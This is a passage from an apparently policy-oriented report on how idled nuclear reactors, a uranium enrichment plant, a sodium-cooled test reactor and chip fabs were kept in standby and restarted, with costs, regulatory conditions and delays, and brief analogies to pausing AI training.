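| January 2027 | Review of how the plant finds and corrects its own problems |
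| February 2027 | Emergency exercise |
| March 2027 | Test of the plan for defending the site |
| April 2027 | Second operator licensing exam |

Forecasts of the restart date differ by about half a year. In July 2026, NRC officials said the plant was on track to produce power by the middle of 2027, The Express reported. In August, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, forecast a restart in the second half of 2027 (Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026)), and Acharya gave late 2027.

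The later dates look more realistic. Constellation cannot load fuel until the NRC approves its main requests, which Moore says will happen after the February exercise. A restart in mid-2027 would leave four or five months to load the fuel, test the plant and bring it up to power. Palisades regained operating status in August 2025 and was still not running at the end of November 2026, 15 months later. Constellation should need less time because it is trying to finish more of its repairs before its reactor regains operating status, but the schedule leaves little time to deal with a mishap like the one at Palisades, where a fuel assembly tipped over.

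Local opinion appears mostly favourable. News outlets found that most people at a public meeting in February 2026 supported the restart, while some raised concerns or opposed it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026). The NRC then invited requests for a formal hearing. At a July meeting on emergency planning, its officials tried to calm fears that came partly from memories of the 1979 accident. An operator cannot restore emergency planning alone, because the five counties with territory within 10 miles of the plant, and their local governments, must again be ready to protect people in an accident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which took on its role in such planning after 1979, will grade them, the state and Constellation in the February exercise.

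### Duane Arnold

A third American plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in 2020 and is also preparing to restart. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, describes all three restarts as following the same federal approach, and the NRC is applying what it learned at Palisades to Duane Arnold too. Duane Arnold should help show how much of the difficulty at Palisades came from being first. Sharing a legal route can reduce an owner's disputes with the regulator, but each plant still has to repair its own equipment and train its own operators.

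## Browns Ferry 1 and Japan's reactors: years idle with the licence kept

Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama and most of Japan's reactors stopped for safety reasons but were never formally closed. They kept their licences, and their owners could find out from the regulator what they had to do before restarting. The owners of Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold, by contrast, closed their plants permanently and then had to win back the right to run them.

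These halts were long even though the reactors kept their licences. Browns Ferry 1 stood idle for 22 years, from 1985 to 2007. The reactor that Japan restarted in January 2026 had been off for almost 14 years. Palisades gave up its right to operate, yet it was loading fuel again a little over four years after it closed.

### Browns Ferry: a safety halt that became an economic one

Browns Ferry belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. Its three boiling water reactors boil water inside the reactor vessel and send the steam straight to the turbine, so they have no steam generators like those that cracked at Palisades. The plant is best known for a 1975 fire, which two workers started while using candles to look for air leaks around cables (POWER Magazine, *Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Plant, Athens, Alabama*, 2007). TVA repaired the damage and restarted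 Unit 1 in 1976.

The long halt began in March 1985, when TVA shut all three reactors. The NRC had been fining TVA more than $100,000 a year on average for safety violations at the plant, and Unit 3 had serious incidents in October 1984 and February 1985. Under pressure from Congress and the NRC, TVA also shut its other two reactors, at Sequoyah in Tennessee. More problems then came to light at Browns Ferry, including badly designed cable tray supports, neglected emergency generators and poorly trained operators.

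TVA promised not to restart any unit without the NRC's agreement. In August 1986 it submitted a three-volume plan, which Bill Crouch, the plant's licensing manager, later described to the NRC's outside advisers (NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Plant License Renewal Subcommittee*, 2005). One volume covered the management of the whole company and another covered Browns Ferry, including special programmes on earthquakes and fire protection. The NRC accepted the plan, which gave TVA a list of work to complete but no deadline.

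TVA used the list to restart Unit 2 in 1991 and Unit 3 in 1995. In 1996 the NRC took Unit 1 off its watch list of troubled plants, on the understanding that TVA would put it through the same programme as Unit 3 and ask the NRC before starting it. TVA had put off deciding whether to restart Unit 1 at all, and its board did not approve the restart until May 2002, after demand for power had grown.

The 22 years therefore break down into roughly ten in which TVA reformed itself and repaired the other two units, seven in which it had no pressing use for a third, and five of restart work. The NRC's conditions can't explain the middle seven, because by then TVA had already met them for the other two units.

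### What layup saved and what it missed

TVA took the fuel out of Unit 1 and kept most of its systems in layup. Before the restart, NRC staff asked how much of the old piping was still sound. *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information* (Abney, 2005) gives TVA's evidence. Most of the pipe had been dry. Inspectors used ultrasound to measure its thickness at low points, where water would have collected if the drying had failed, and at places where earlier operation might have worn the metal. All the pipe that TVA kept had walls thicker than the manufacturer's minimum of 87.5% of nominal thickness.

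The exceptions were in systems that carry untreated river water. Workers had drained one loop of service-water pipe, but an underground connection to the river kept it damp, and the part inside the reactor building had become too thin to use. About 3,000 feet of cooling-water pipe had also become too thin to use.

The reactor vessel stayed full of purified, flowing water below 120°F (49°C). TVA argued that at this temperature, with chloride and sulphate kept low, stress corrosion cracking was not a concern however long the halt lasted, and cited fuel pools, which hold similar water for decades. The NRC's staff were also worried about corrosion by microbes, which grow in still water, and about damage that might start only when dry pipes became wet again. On microbes, TVA relied on its measurements of pipe thickness, and it had been adding biocide to the water in the pipes still in use since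 1995. Those pipes were needed because some of Unit 1's systems also served the two neighbouring reactors, an advantage a single-reactor plant doesn't have.

### What the $1.84 billion paid for

The restart cost about $1.84 billion through the 2007 financial year, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Unit 1 Operating Issues* (2008). The inspectors took this figure from TVA's controller and did not audit it. TVA's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* rounds it up to $1.9 billion. For a 1,155-megawatt unit, that is about $1,600 per kilowatt, not adjusted for inflation. The figure covers the restart project, so it excludes upkeep during the 17 years before the project.

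For this money, TVA replaced 200 miles of electrical cable and eight miles of pipe, fitted digital controls, and replaced or refurbished the large pumps and motors (TVA, 2007). The work took more than 15 million hours on the plant and another 4 million of engineering and design.

Much of this had little to do with decay. Crouch told the advisers that the old steam pipes to the feedwater heaters could probably have lasted one to four more fuel cycles, but TVA replaced them with a tougher alloy anyway, as it was doing at the other two units. It also installed bigger pumps so that the reactor could later produce 20% more power, and designed the changes for a 60-year life instead of 40. Crouch said the extra power and the extra 20 years were integral to the decision to restart. The $1.84 billion is therefore a poor measure of the damage from 22 idle years, and an owner who only wanted the old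 plant back might have paid much less.

In 2002, TVA expected Browns Ferry 1 to take seven or eight years to earn back its cost. By 2007, higher power prices had cut that estimate to about two and a half years, and TVA estimated its first-year savings on purchased electricity at nearly $800 million.

### How the regulator decided

Four years before Unit 1 restarted, the NRC wrote a separate set of rules for it, *Browns Ferry Unit 1 Restart Project Inspection Program* (2003). Normal inspections are designed for plants that can already run safely, and Unit 1 had missed two decades of new requirements. A panel of NRC staff, formed about a year before start-up, had to recommend the restart in writing. The head of the NRC's regional office then made the decision, after the commissioners had been briefed and the official in charge of reactor regulation had agreed. Normal supervision was to return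 one area of safety at a time.

Modern Power Systems reported that TVA had to finish 10,000 items, from large design changes to small paperwork errors, before it could load fuel in December 2006. For each system, engineers listed every test and requirement that applied, then worked through a sequence of checks before handing the system to the operators. They had devised the method for Unit 2 and revised it for Unit 3.

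Two consultants to the advisory committee still had doubts. Graham Leitch asked how the record of Units 2 and 3 could support a longer licence for a unit that had hardly run and was due to run at higher power. John Barton asked why TVA planned no tests of sudden disturbances on what was "basically a new plant". By the time of the restart, the test programme did include deliberately triggering automatic shutdowns while the reactor was at power. The NRC approved the restart on 15 May 2007 (NRC, 2007), and operators started the nuclear reaction a week later.

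### Five shutdowns in six months

Unit 1 then had five scrams, or sudden shutdowns, in its first six months, and the NRC increased its supervision. The inspector general traced only one directly to a part that the restart crews had fitted wrongly. Another came from a fitting that the original builders had installed badly, and two involved flaws in the original design, one of which TVA had failed to diagnose after an earlier scram. In the fifth, a tube wore through because a wooden support was missing and the tube rubbed against a metal hanger.

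Most of these defects existed before the shutdown. Unit 1 had run for only about ten years before 2007, whereas by 2005 Unit 2 had run for 23 years and Unit 3 for 18, so operators had had less time to find Unit 1's defects. Inspectors can measure the thickness of an idle pipe, but some faults appear only when a plant is hot and vibrating. The inspector general also asked whether managers, whose bonuses depended on meeting milestones, had rushed the work, and found no sign that they had.

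A more serious fault came to light later, in October 2010, when a valve in one of the emergency cooling loops failed to open as operators tried to use the loop during a refuelling shutdown. The NRC rated this a red finding, its most serious grade, and upheld the rating when TVA appealed (*Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation*, 2011). Nuclear Street's *TVA Resolves Red NRC Finding at Browns Ferry 1* (2014) reported that the equipment had not worked since late 2007, within months of the restart. TVA budgeted $130 million for safety improvements and satisfied the NRC on the finding in 2014, although the extra supervision continued for a time. More than 1,200 tests before start-up had shown that the plant met its requirements in 2007, but they did not guarantee that it would continue to meet them.

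Restarting the unit was still worthwhile. Its licence now runs until December 2053, according to Nuclear News' *Browns Ferry’s reactors receive subsequent license renewals* (2025), so it may operate for more than twice as long as it stood idle.

### How Japan's whole fleet came to a stop

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 caused meltdowns at three reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan had 54 reactors at the time. They went offline one by one, not under a single order, because Japanese reactors have to shut down for inspection roughly every 13 months and local leaders would not agree to restarts after the accident. The last one running, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi then ran for about a year under provisional rules, after which Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

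The halt thus began before Japan had set the conditions for ending it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012, replacing an agency that had been part of the ministry promoting nuclear power. Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to old reactors as well as new ones. An owner must show that each reactor can survive stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis, stay cool without outside power and limit the release of radioactivity if the core melts. The owner must also build a backup control facility for use after a terrorist attack. The reactor can run before this facility is finished, but may not run if the facility is still unfinished five years after the NRA approves the detailed construction plan.

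In practice, a restart needs the local governor's consent as well as the NRA's approval. No law requires the governor's consent, but power companies have safety agreements with the towns and prefectures around their plants and treat that consent as necessary. Local governments also have to draw up evacuation plans, which the NRA does not review.

Residents can also sue to stop a reactor. In March 2016 a district court ordered Takahama 3 to shut down while it was running with the NRA's approval, and a higher court took a year to reverse the order. The NRA approved the design of Tokai 2, near Tokyo, in 2018, but another court barred the reactor from operating in 2021 because it found the evacuation plans inadequate.

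Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, counts 15 of the 54 reactors as restarted, and the number was still 15 in October (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). Owners have given up at least 21, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. That leaves at most 18 idle reactors that might return. Some have poor prospects, such as Tsuruga 2, which the NRA refused in 2024 because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Nuclear output reached 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026), around a third of the level before the accident.

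### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the coast of Niigata prefecture, has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. It belongs to TEPCO, so its restart depended on whether people would trust the company responsible for Fukushima. Unit 6 stopped in March 2012. In September 2013 TEPCO applied to restart Units 6 and 7, and the NRA approved their basic design in December 2017.

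TEPCO then failed on security. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to get into the control room, and the company also left broken intruder detectors without proper substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban lasted until December 2023. To have it lifted, TEPCO had to persuade inspectors that its staff and managers now took security seriously, which it could not do by adding concrete or pumps.

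Unit 7 was ready before Unit 6. TEPCO loaded its fuel in April 2024 and finished the main checks that June, but Niigata had not consented to a restart. This political delay led the reactor to fail a technical condition, because the five-year deadline for its anti-terrorism facility passed in October 2025 with the building unfinished. Unit 7 could not restart, so TEPCO turned to Unit 6, which had until 2029. In November 2026 TEPCO postponed Unit 7 by more than a year because work on the facility was behind schedule again, as Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported.

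Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, accepted the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly, which had earlier refused to hold a referendum, backed him in a vote on 22 December. In a survey the prefecture published that autumn, about 60% of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met. TEPCO had promised the prefecture ¥100 billion over ten years.

Operators started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, a day late because a test had revealed a wrongly set control-rod alarm. Just over a day later, they shut it down again after another alarm in the equipment that moves the control rods. They restarted it on 9 February. The faults were small, and a slow start-up is partly meant to find them, but they came after almost 14 years of preparation.

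The safety upgrades at the plant have cost TEPCO more than ¥1.1 trillion, or over $7 billion. It also had to pay for staff, inspections and maintenance at seven reactors that produced no electricity. TEPCO has estimated that running one of the big units improves its profits by about ¥100 billion a year. At that rate, it would have lost nearly ¥1.4 trillion from Unit 6 alone during the halt, more than the upgrades cost for the whole site, though this figure is rough because fuel prices changed a great deal over that time.

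Even if Kashiwazaki-Kariwa meets every requirement for restarting, it could still have to stop because it has run out of room for used fuel. Yamaguchi reports that Unit 6's fuel pool is 88% full and that the plant is one of three whose pools will fill up within five years. Japan has no permanent store to send the fuel to.

### Operators who had never run a reactor

Someone who joined Kashiwazaki-Kariwa straight from high school in the spring of 2012 was over 30 when the plant ran again. If TEPCO had hired at a steady rate and employees stayed for 40 years, about a third of the plant's staff would have joined during the halt and never worked with a running reactor there. The share was probably higher among control room operators, who tend to be younger than the workforce as a whole.

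Browns Ferry had a much easier time. TVA's operators hold licences for all three units, so after 1991 they could run a working reactor of nearly the same design at the same site. The engineers who led the recovery of Unit 1 had also worked on recovering Units 2 and 3.

TEPCO could not copy this arrangement. All its reactors are boiling water reactors, and every reactor that Japan restarted before October 2024 was a pressurised water reactor, the other main type. For more than 12 years, operators could not watch a boiling water reactor run in Japan. Simulators were not a full substitute because they do not reproduce a real plant's leaks and vibrations. When one owner stops alone, its newcomers can still learn elsewhere in the industry, but they lose that option when the whole industry halts together.

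### Technical and political conditions

Japan's restarts show which kind of condition took longer to meet. The table divides the time after each owner's application into three parts.

| Reactor | Application to design approval | Approval to local consent | Consent to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | 14 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| Onagawa 2 | 6 years 2 months | 9 months | 4 years |
| Shimane 2 | 7 years 9 months | 9 months | 2 years 6 months |
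| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 4 years 3 months | 8 years | 1 month |

At the first three, most of the time went on technical work (the NRA's review and construction), and the middle column is short. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the middle column is eight years, but politics caused only part of that. The eight years include a security ban of two years and eight months, and construction continued during the same period. Unit 7 gives a cleaner measure of the political delay, since it was ready in June 2024 and Niigata did not consent until 18 months later.

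The political conditions were harder to plan for than the NRA's standards, which an owner could read and then meet by, for example, building a higher sea wall. Nobody had published what would satisfy a governor, and that could change at an election. At Browns Ferry, TVA needed only the NRC's agreement and knew which official would give it.

The published conditions also did not commit owners to restarting. TVA left Unit 1 idle for years after it knew how to restart it, and Japanese owners scrapped many older reactors because upgrading them would have cost too much. A halt had to last at least until the conditions were met, and how much longer it lasted depended on the owner's interest in the plant.

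They are also only as good as the evidence owners submit, as conditions for restarting AI training would be. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, south-west of Tokyo. In July the NRA announced that the company had tried to hide data after the investigation began. Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart Hamaoka 3 and 4.

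## Portsmouth and the Fast Flux Test Facility: governments paying for readiness

The owners of the power reactors paid to restart them because they expected to sell electricity. The US Department of Energy kept two other idle facilities ready because the country might one day need what they produced. These were a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the Fast Flux Test Facility, a research reactor in Washington State. Keeping them ready was in effect insurance, like the department's continued readiness to test nuclear weapons. The department never restarted either facility.

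### Why Portsmouth closed and why the government kept it

Portsmouth enriched uranium for nuclear fuel. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most power reactors, and their fuel needs up to 5%. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a gas of uranium and fluorine through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more easily, so each barrier enriches the gas a little. USEC's *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of the company that ran the plant, says reaching 4% takes at least 1,200 stages in a row. The compressors use a great deal of electricity.

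The government sold USEC, then a government corporation, to private investors in 1998. USEC leased Portsmouth and a similar plant at Paducah, Kentucky, but the world had too much enrichment capacity and the company could not run both plants efficiently. It had promised the Treasury to keep both open until January 2005, with some exceptions, including one that allowed a closure if its credit rating fell below investment grade. Its rating fell that low in February 2000, according to *USEC Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant "Cold Standby" Plan* (2001), a legal opinion from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. USEC announced Portsmouth's closure four months later, and production stopped on 11 May 2001 (USEC, 2001).

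That left Paducah as the only enrichment plant in the country. About half of the enriched uranium USEC sold already came from Russia, which was diluting uranium from dismantled warheads into reactor fuel. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000) counted five delays in these deliveries since 1995, three of them because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received in part payment. In *H.R. 3343*, Strickland (2002), the congressman whose district included the Portsmouth plant, put American demand at 11 million separative work units (SWU, the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year, of which imports supplied about 8.5 million. He called cold standby an "insurance policy" against interruptions.

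In October 2000 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, announced that the department would keep Portsmouth in cold standby for five years while it tested a pilot centrifuge plant, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it and need far less electricity than Portsmouth's existing process. Richardson wanted to pay from a fund left over from USEC's time as a government corporation, but GAO concluded in January 2001 that the law did not allow this. The incoming Bush administration put the plan on hold, according to Government Executive's *GAO says DOE misused funds to keep privatized plant open* (2001). In April, a month before production ended, the department found the money elsewhere in its budget.

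### What cold standby involved

The department kept only part of the plant restartable, enough to produce 3 million SWU a year, or about a quarter of American demand. According to Strickland's statement, crews treated the equipment to remove uranium deposits, then filled it with dry air because damp air leaking in would have destroyed the barriers. They also installed leak alarms and kept inspecting and maintaining the equipment.

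They also had to heat the buildings. While the plant ran, its waste heat warmed more than eight million square feet of floor space. Without that heat, water in the fire protection pipes could freeze and burst them, and the cold could damage transformers and instruments. The Department of Energy's *Uranium Facilities Maintenance and Remediation*, a budget request for 2002, lists a new heat source among the urgent needs.

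The plan also required the department to retain many of the plant's operators and maintenance workers. The Ironton Tribune's *Piketon plant on ‘standby’* (2000) reported Richardson's claim that the project would keep about 1,900 employees working, though that figure seems to include people working on centrifuges.

In January 2001 GAO estimated that restarting Portsmouth would take two to three years. USEC later promised in its contract to be able to restart it in 18 to 24 months, but nobody ever tested this. For the first 20 months of the programme, the department paid for the ability to restart the plant without having approved a plan for doing so.

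Even a restart in 18 months would have been too slow for the kind of interruption that had prompted the programme. The longest Russian delay had lasted through much of 1997. Utilities and USEC would have needed enough fuel in stock to cover the first year and a half of any crisis. Portsmouth therefore protected against a lasting loss of supply, such as the end of the Russian agreement or the closure of Paducah, but very little against another late shipment.

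The protection was also expensive. By 2003 the department expected to spend an average of about $80 million a year, or roughly $27 for each SWU of annual capacity. USEC had paid Russia an average of $85 per SWU since 1995, so the holding cost was nearly a third of the value of the enrichment it insured, and a restart would have cost extra.

### The 2003 audit

In December 2000 the Department of Energy estimated that standby would last four years and cost $210 million. By 2003, when its Office of Inspector General audited the programme, the estimate had risen to $399 million over five years. The extra year explains only part of the increase, because the average annual cost also rose, from about $53 million to $80 million. The auditors identified four reasons for the higher cost.

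| Source of growth | Amount |
|---|---|
| Higher overheads charged by USEC | $90 million |
| One more year of standby | $71 million |
| Removal of uranium deposits | Up to $61 million |
| A second contractor to oversee the work | $10 million |

These amounts add up to more than the $189 million increase because they overlap. Some of the extra overheads also appear in the other items, and the original estimate already included some removal of deposits.

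The overheads rose partly because the cost of workers' benefits changed, and partly because fewer of USEC's other activities shared the overheads than it had expected. A site's fixed costs do not fall in proportion to its output, so when production stops, whoever pays for the idle plant has to cover a larger share of them. This would be easier for an AI company that stopped training but kept selling access to its models, since the sales could cover part of the overheads.

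Not all of the money for removing uranium deposits went towards keeping the plant ready to restart. Removing them helps a plant run well after a restart, but it also makes dismantling cheaper and safer. The department had budgeted only for the work a restart required, and its clean-up office then paid USEC for a different programme. The auditors could not compare the two because the cost and technical scope of the original work were not clear enough.

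The lack of a clear end date mattered because the replacement plans changed. The first plan would have ended standby in September 2005 and brought a government-funded centrifuge plant to adequate output by September 2008. The government never built that plant. In 2002 USEC agreed to deploy centrifuges commercially, with comparable production from September 2011, but the department extended standby only to 2006. A restart ordered at the last moment would have taken about two years, so the country would have had neither Portsmouth nor the centrifuges as a backup for at least three years.

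Keeping the plant ready for three more years would have closed this gap but cost another $220 million, bringing the total to $619 million, almost three times the original estimate. Managers replied that the fuel supply had become more secure and that a delay in the centrifuges would not necessarily require a longer standby. They may have been right. The Department of Energy's *Enrichment Activities*, an official summary, notes that USEC had promised in 2002 to keep Paducah running until it had new technology. But the managers had based their view on informal, undocumented reviews, so the auditors could not assess whether it was sound.

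Two offices split responsibility for standby. The nuclear energy office set the policy and negotiated with USEC over centrifuges, while the environmental office, whose main job was cleaning up old sites, ran standby and paid for it. The nuclear energy office agreed to a replacement date of 2011, but the environmental office planned to end standby in 2006. Almost three years into the programme, the department still had no complete baseline, meaning an agreed statement of the work, cost and schedule for judging changes.

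USEC had a strong position in negotiations with the Department of Energy because only USEC had the authority to operate the plant and knew how to restart its thousands of pieces of specialised equipment. Two years after the work began, the two sides had still not settled a final contract, and the department had failed to get USEC to accept lower overhead rates. The department did have some leverage, since it withheld 15% of the costs on each invoice and refused to pay for 2,518 hours of training in September 2003. Even so, a government that pays a company to hold a facility ready cannot easily replace that company if only its staff know how to restart the facility. The same would apply if a government paid an AI company to keep a training team together during a pause.

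The department had noted that a restart would become harder and more expensive the longer standby lasted. The auditors recommended a documented review of whether the country still needed the programme, taking into account restart costs and other sources of supply, and the department agreed.

### The end of standby in 2005

Cold standby ended with the 2005 financial year, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*. The first plan had set the same date, but it assumed centrifuges by 2008, and the history now gave 2012 for full operation. The department had tied the end of standby to the arrival of the centrifuges, yet it ended standby on the original date despite their delay. If spending had followed the 2003 projection, dropping the last year would have cut the total to about $328 million.

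USEC stayed on to prepare the plant for decommissioning, a stage that the Department of Energy's *D&D Planning and Future Vision* calls cold shutdown. Here the term does not refer to the reactor operating mode of the same name. Workers deactivated equipment, drained oils and removed more uranium deposits. The department's *Portsmouth EM Project(s) Baseline Summary* (2008) later put the lifetime cost of dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site at about $9.7 billion, a much larger expense that standby had also postponed.

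The standby money could have been well spent even though no crisis came, just as fire insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire. That depends on how likely a long interruption was and how much damage it would have done. The department studied the risks before it started, but it kept no proper record of how its view of them changed.

### A test reactor that had lost its purpose

The Fast Flux Test Facility, on the Hanford nuclear site, began full operation in 1982. It tested fuels and materials for breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more fuel than they use. The government had built it to support a breeder project at Clinch River, Tennessee, which ended in 1983. Three years later the Department of Energy shifted its research to a different type of fuel, already used by an older reactor in Idaho.

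The Hanford reactor cost nearly $90 million a year to run. The department could not find enough work to pay for it and planned to close it on 1 April 1992. GAO's *Fast Flux Test Facility on Standby, Awaiting DOE Decision on Future Missions* (1992) reports that less than three weeks before that date, the energy secretary chose standby instead, to allow more time for a new mission to appear.

The Fast Flux Test Facility had to be kept hot during standby because its coolant, sodium, is solid at room temperature. The reactor used liquid sodium because it carries heat well and, unlike water, does not slow neutrons much. If the sodium froze, it would block the pipes, and because it expands as it melts, careless reheating could damage them. The Department of Energy therefore kept the main cooling system at about 200 °C, with the sodium circulating, even after workers had removed the fuel. The department's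 *Record of Decision for the Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2001) describes this arrangement, although it dates the start of standby to 1993.

In 1992 the department expected standby to cost $50 million to $60 million a year, so stopping the reactor would save well under half of its running cost. People often cite a lower figure of $40 million, which matches the top of the $30 million to $40 million range that Nuclear Engineering International gave when the department finally ordered the closure. That figure probably describes the later years, after the fuel had gone. At these rates, nine years of standby would have cost between $270 million and $540 million.

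Besides keeping the sodium hot, the money paid for work to keep a restart possible. *Engineering Change Notice* (Gantt, 1999) set out the plan for the financial year 2000, which was to preserve the plant's "hardware, software, and personnel". Staff had to prevent important systems from decaying, keep the safety documents and drawings up to date, and maintain key qualifications and training. They were also repairing fuel-handling equipment and testing new controls. This work slowed the plant's decay but did not stop it from becoming obsolete. According to the 2001 decision, a restart would require mechanical upgrades and the replacement of outdated control and computer systems.

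The department also kept the Fuels and Materials Examination Facility next door ready for a mission, though it had never used the building since finishing it in the early 1980s. In 1998 it cut the cost by turning off many systems, but left on the fire protection, the lighting and enough heat to stop the water pipes from freezing.

### The search for a mission

The department and its contractors considered one use after another for the reactor.

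| Period | Possible mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Plutonium-238, a power source for spacecraft | Rejected as too costly and too slow |
| 1990–1992 | Research for other users, isotopes, sale of electricity | Rejected, mostly for lack of income |
| 1991–1992 | Plutonium-238 again, and tritium for nuclear weapons | Standby during further study |
| 1997–1999 | Tritium | Ruled out in March 1999 |
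| 1999–2001 | Medical isotopes, plutonium-238 and civilian research together | No firm commitments from users |
| 2001 | A private company's proposal | Rejected over legal and financial liabilities |

In the early 1990s Westinghouse Hanford, the contractor that ran the reactor, estimated that the smaller missions would bring in less than $20 million in the first year, rising to half or more of the running cost within five years. The department refused to take that risk. Producing plutonium-238 might have covered most or all of the cost, but existing stocks were large enough that the reactor would not be needed for this before 1996. By 1998 the department had concluded that restarting it for plutonium-238 alone would not be cost-effective.

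It was still reasonable to hesitate, because closure would remove a rare capability. The reactor was the last sodium-cooled one in the United States, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Fast Flux Test Reactor* (2005). But every new study extended the wait, and a possible use was enough to justify another study even when no customer had promised to pay. One option the department formally assessed in 2000 was to leave the reactor in standby for 35 years, which would have cost $1.4 billion at $40 million a year.

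Local interests also favoured waiting. The state governor's office and Westinghouse Hanford marketed the reactor's services abroad, and members of Congress asked for more options. At Portsmouth, Ohio's governor and both its senators pressed for standby, and Richardson promised workers there "job security" as well as energy security. Jobs and contracts gave some supporters of each programme a reason to want standby to continue whether or not the country needed the insurance, though this does not prove that either programme was unjustified.

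In January 2001 the department decided to close the reactor permanently and to make plutonium-238 in two reactors that were already running. The new energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, held a 90-day review of other possible uses for the closed reactor, then confirmed the decision and called a restart impractical.

### The price of restarting, before and after deactivation

In 2000 Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposed the restart, put its cost at more than $284 million, plus $100 million a year to operate the reactor. The Columbia Basin Consulting Group's *Siting Study For Hanford Advanced Fuels Test & Research Center* gave the next estimate in April 2007, after deactivation had begun: about $500 million, and 60 to 66 months until the reactor could start a nuclear reaction. The consultants called this schedule "aggressive but achievable". Their plan was to use the reactor for a different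 purpose, testing fuel for a new federal programme to recycle nuclear waste.

The second figure is about three-quarters higher than the first, while consumer prices rose by about a fifth in those seven years. The two estimates may not cover the same work, so the difference is not an exact measure of the damage. If anything, it is too small, because Public Citizen had a reason to quote a high cost, while the consultants worked for a local development council that wanted the reactor back.

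The consultants found no technical obstacle to a restart and credited the staff with keeping the plant's documents in good order. But they recommended physically examining the pipes to confirm they were still fit for use. As at Palisades, the case for restarting came before anyone had fully checked the equipment.

The department did not restart the reactor, and closing it has taken far longer than expected. Nuclear Engineering International had reported that the shutdown could take about five years and cost as much as $300 million. *Environmental Cost Estimate* (2023), by Hanford's clean-up contractor, CPCCO, shows that the plans for the complex and their cost were still being worked out more than two decades after the decision to close it.

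## Semiconductor fabs: idling in chip downturns and restarting after outages

The Department of Energy kept Portsmouth and the Fast Flux Test Facility ready for demand that never came. Demand for chips falls and recovers every few years, so a fab owner with too much capacity can expect to need it again fairly soon. Even so, owners in a slump usually start fewer wafers, leave some machines idle or delay equipping a new building rather than switch off a whole fab. Accidents cause most whole-fab shutdowns, and because these shutdowns have exact dates, they are the best evidence of how long a fab takes to restart.

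### Why fabs run day and night

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon up to 300 mm across. Its machines, called tools, deposit layers of material on each wafer, print patterns, etch some of the material away and polish the surface. A wafer goes through hundreds of these steps, which together can take three months for an advanced chip.

A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a chip, so fans push filtered air through the production hall, or cleanroom, at all hours. Between steps, tools rinse the wafers in ultrapure water, which has almost no salts, organic matter or bacteria. This water has to keep moving, because bacteria grow in pipes where it stands still. Many tools work under vacuum, and their pumps keep out air and moisture. Others need a steady supply of nitrogen or of gases that are toxic or flammable, so the exhaust fans and gas detectors must run even when the fab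 is idle.

NXP, which makes chips for cars, described restarting its two fabs in Austin, Texas, in 2021. Each fab has just under 1,000 tools in a cleanroom where the temperature may vary by only about one degree. If power, gas or water fails for even a fraction of a second, production pauses and staff must recheck the equipment and the wafers.

In July 2022, lightning caused a momentary drop in the supply voltage at Renesas's Kawashiri chip fab in southern Japan, and about 90% of the production equipment stopped, according to SemiMedia's *Renesas closes chip factory due to lightning strike* (2022). The fab took six days to return to full capacity. It lost about a week's output to damaged wafers and downtime, SemiMedia (2022) later reported.

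A planned stop protects the wafers but is slow. NXP normally takes about a week to idle one of its fabs safely and another two weeks to restart it. Idling a fab for one week to save electricity could therefore disrupt production for a month.

### Three ways to make fewer chips

The mildest response to a slump is to start fewer wafers. This saves silicon, chemicals and some power, but the owner still pays for the building, the tools and most of the staff. The line keeps running, so nobody has to requalify it, and managers can raise the number of starts again at any time. Cuts and increases both take months to affect sales, because a wafer takes that long to become a finished chip.

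If the owner cuts production further, some tools sit idle. The owner can switch them to a low-power state and postpone their maintenance while the cleanroom around them keeps running. This is close to hot standby, because only the idle tools need testing before they restart and the technicians who know them are still on site. The owner can also move idle tools to another production line, which avoids buying new ones but reduces the old line's capacity.

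Closing the building saves the most money. The owner no longer pays to filter the air, purify the water and staff every shift, although someone still has to remove or guard the chemicals. But to restart the fab, the owner must requalify every tool, and the staff may have left. The fab may also have become obsolete. The Browns Ferry 1 reactor produced the same electricity after 22 idle years as before, whereas a leading-edge fab that closed for even five years would reopen behind its competitors. Owners who close a fab therefore often sell or strip it instead of mothballing it.

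### The memory cuts of 2022 and 2023

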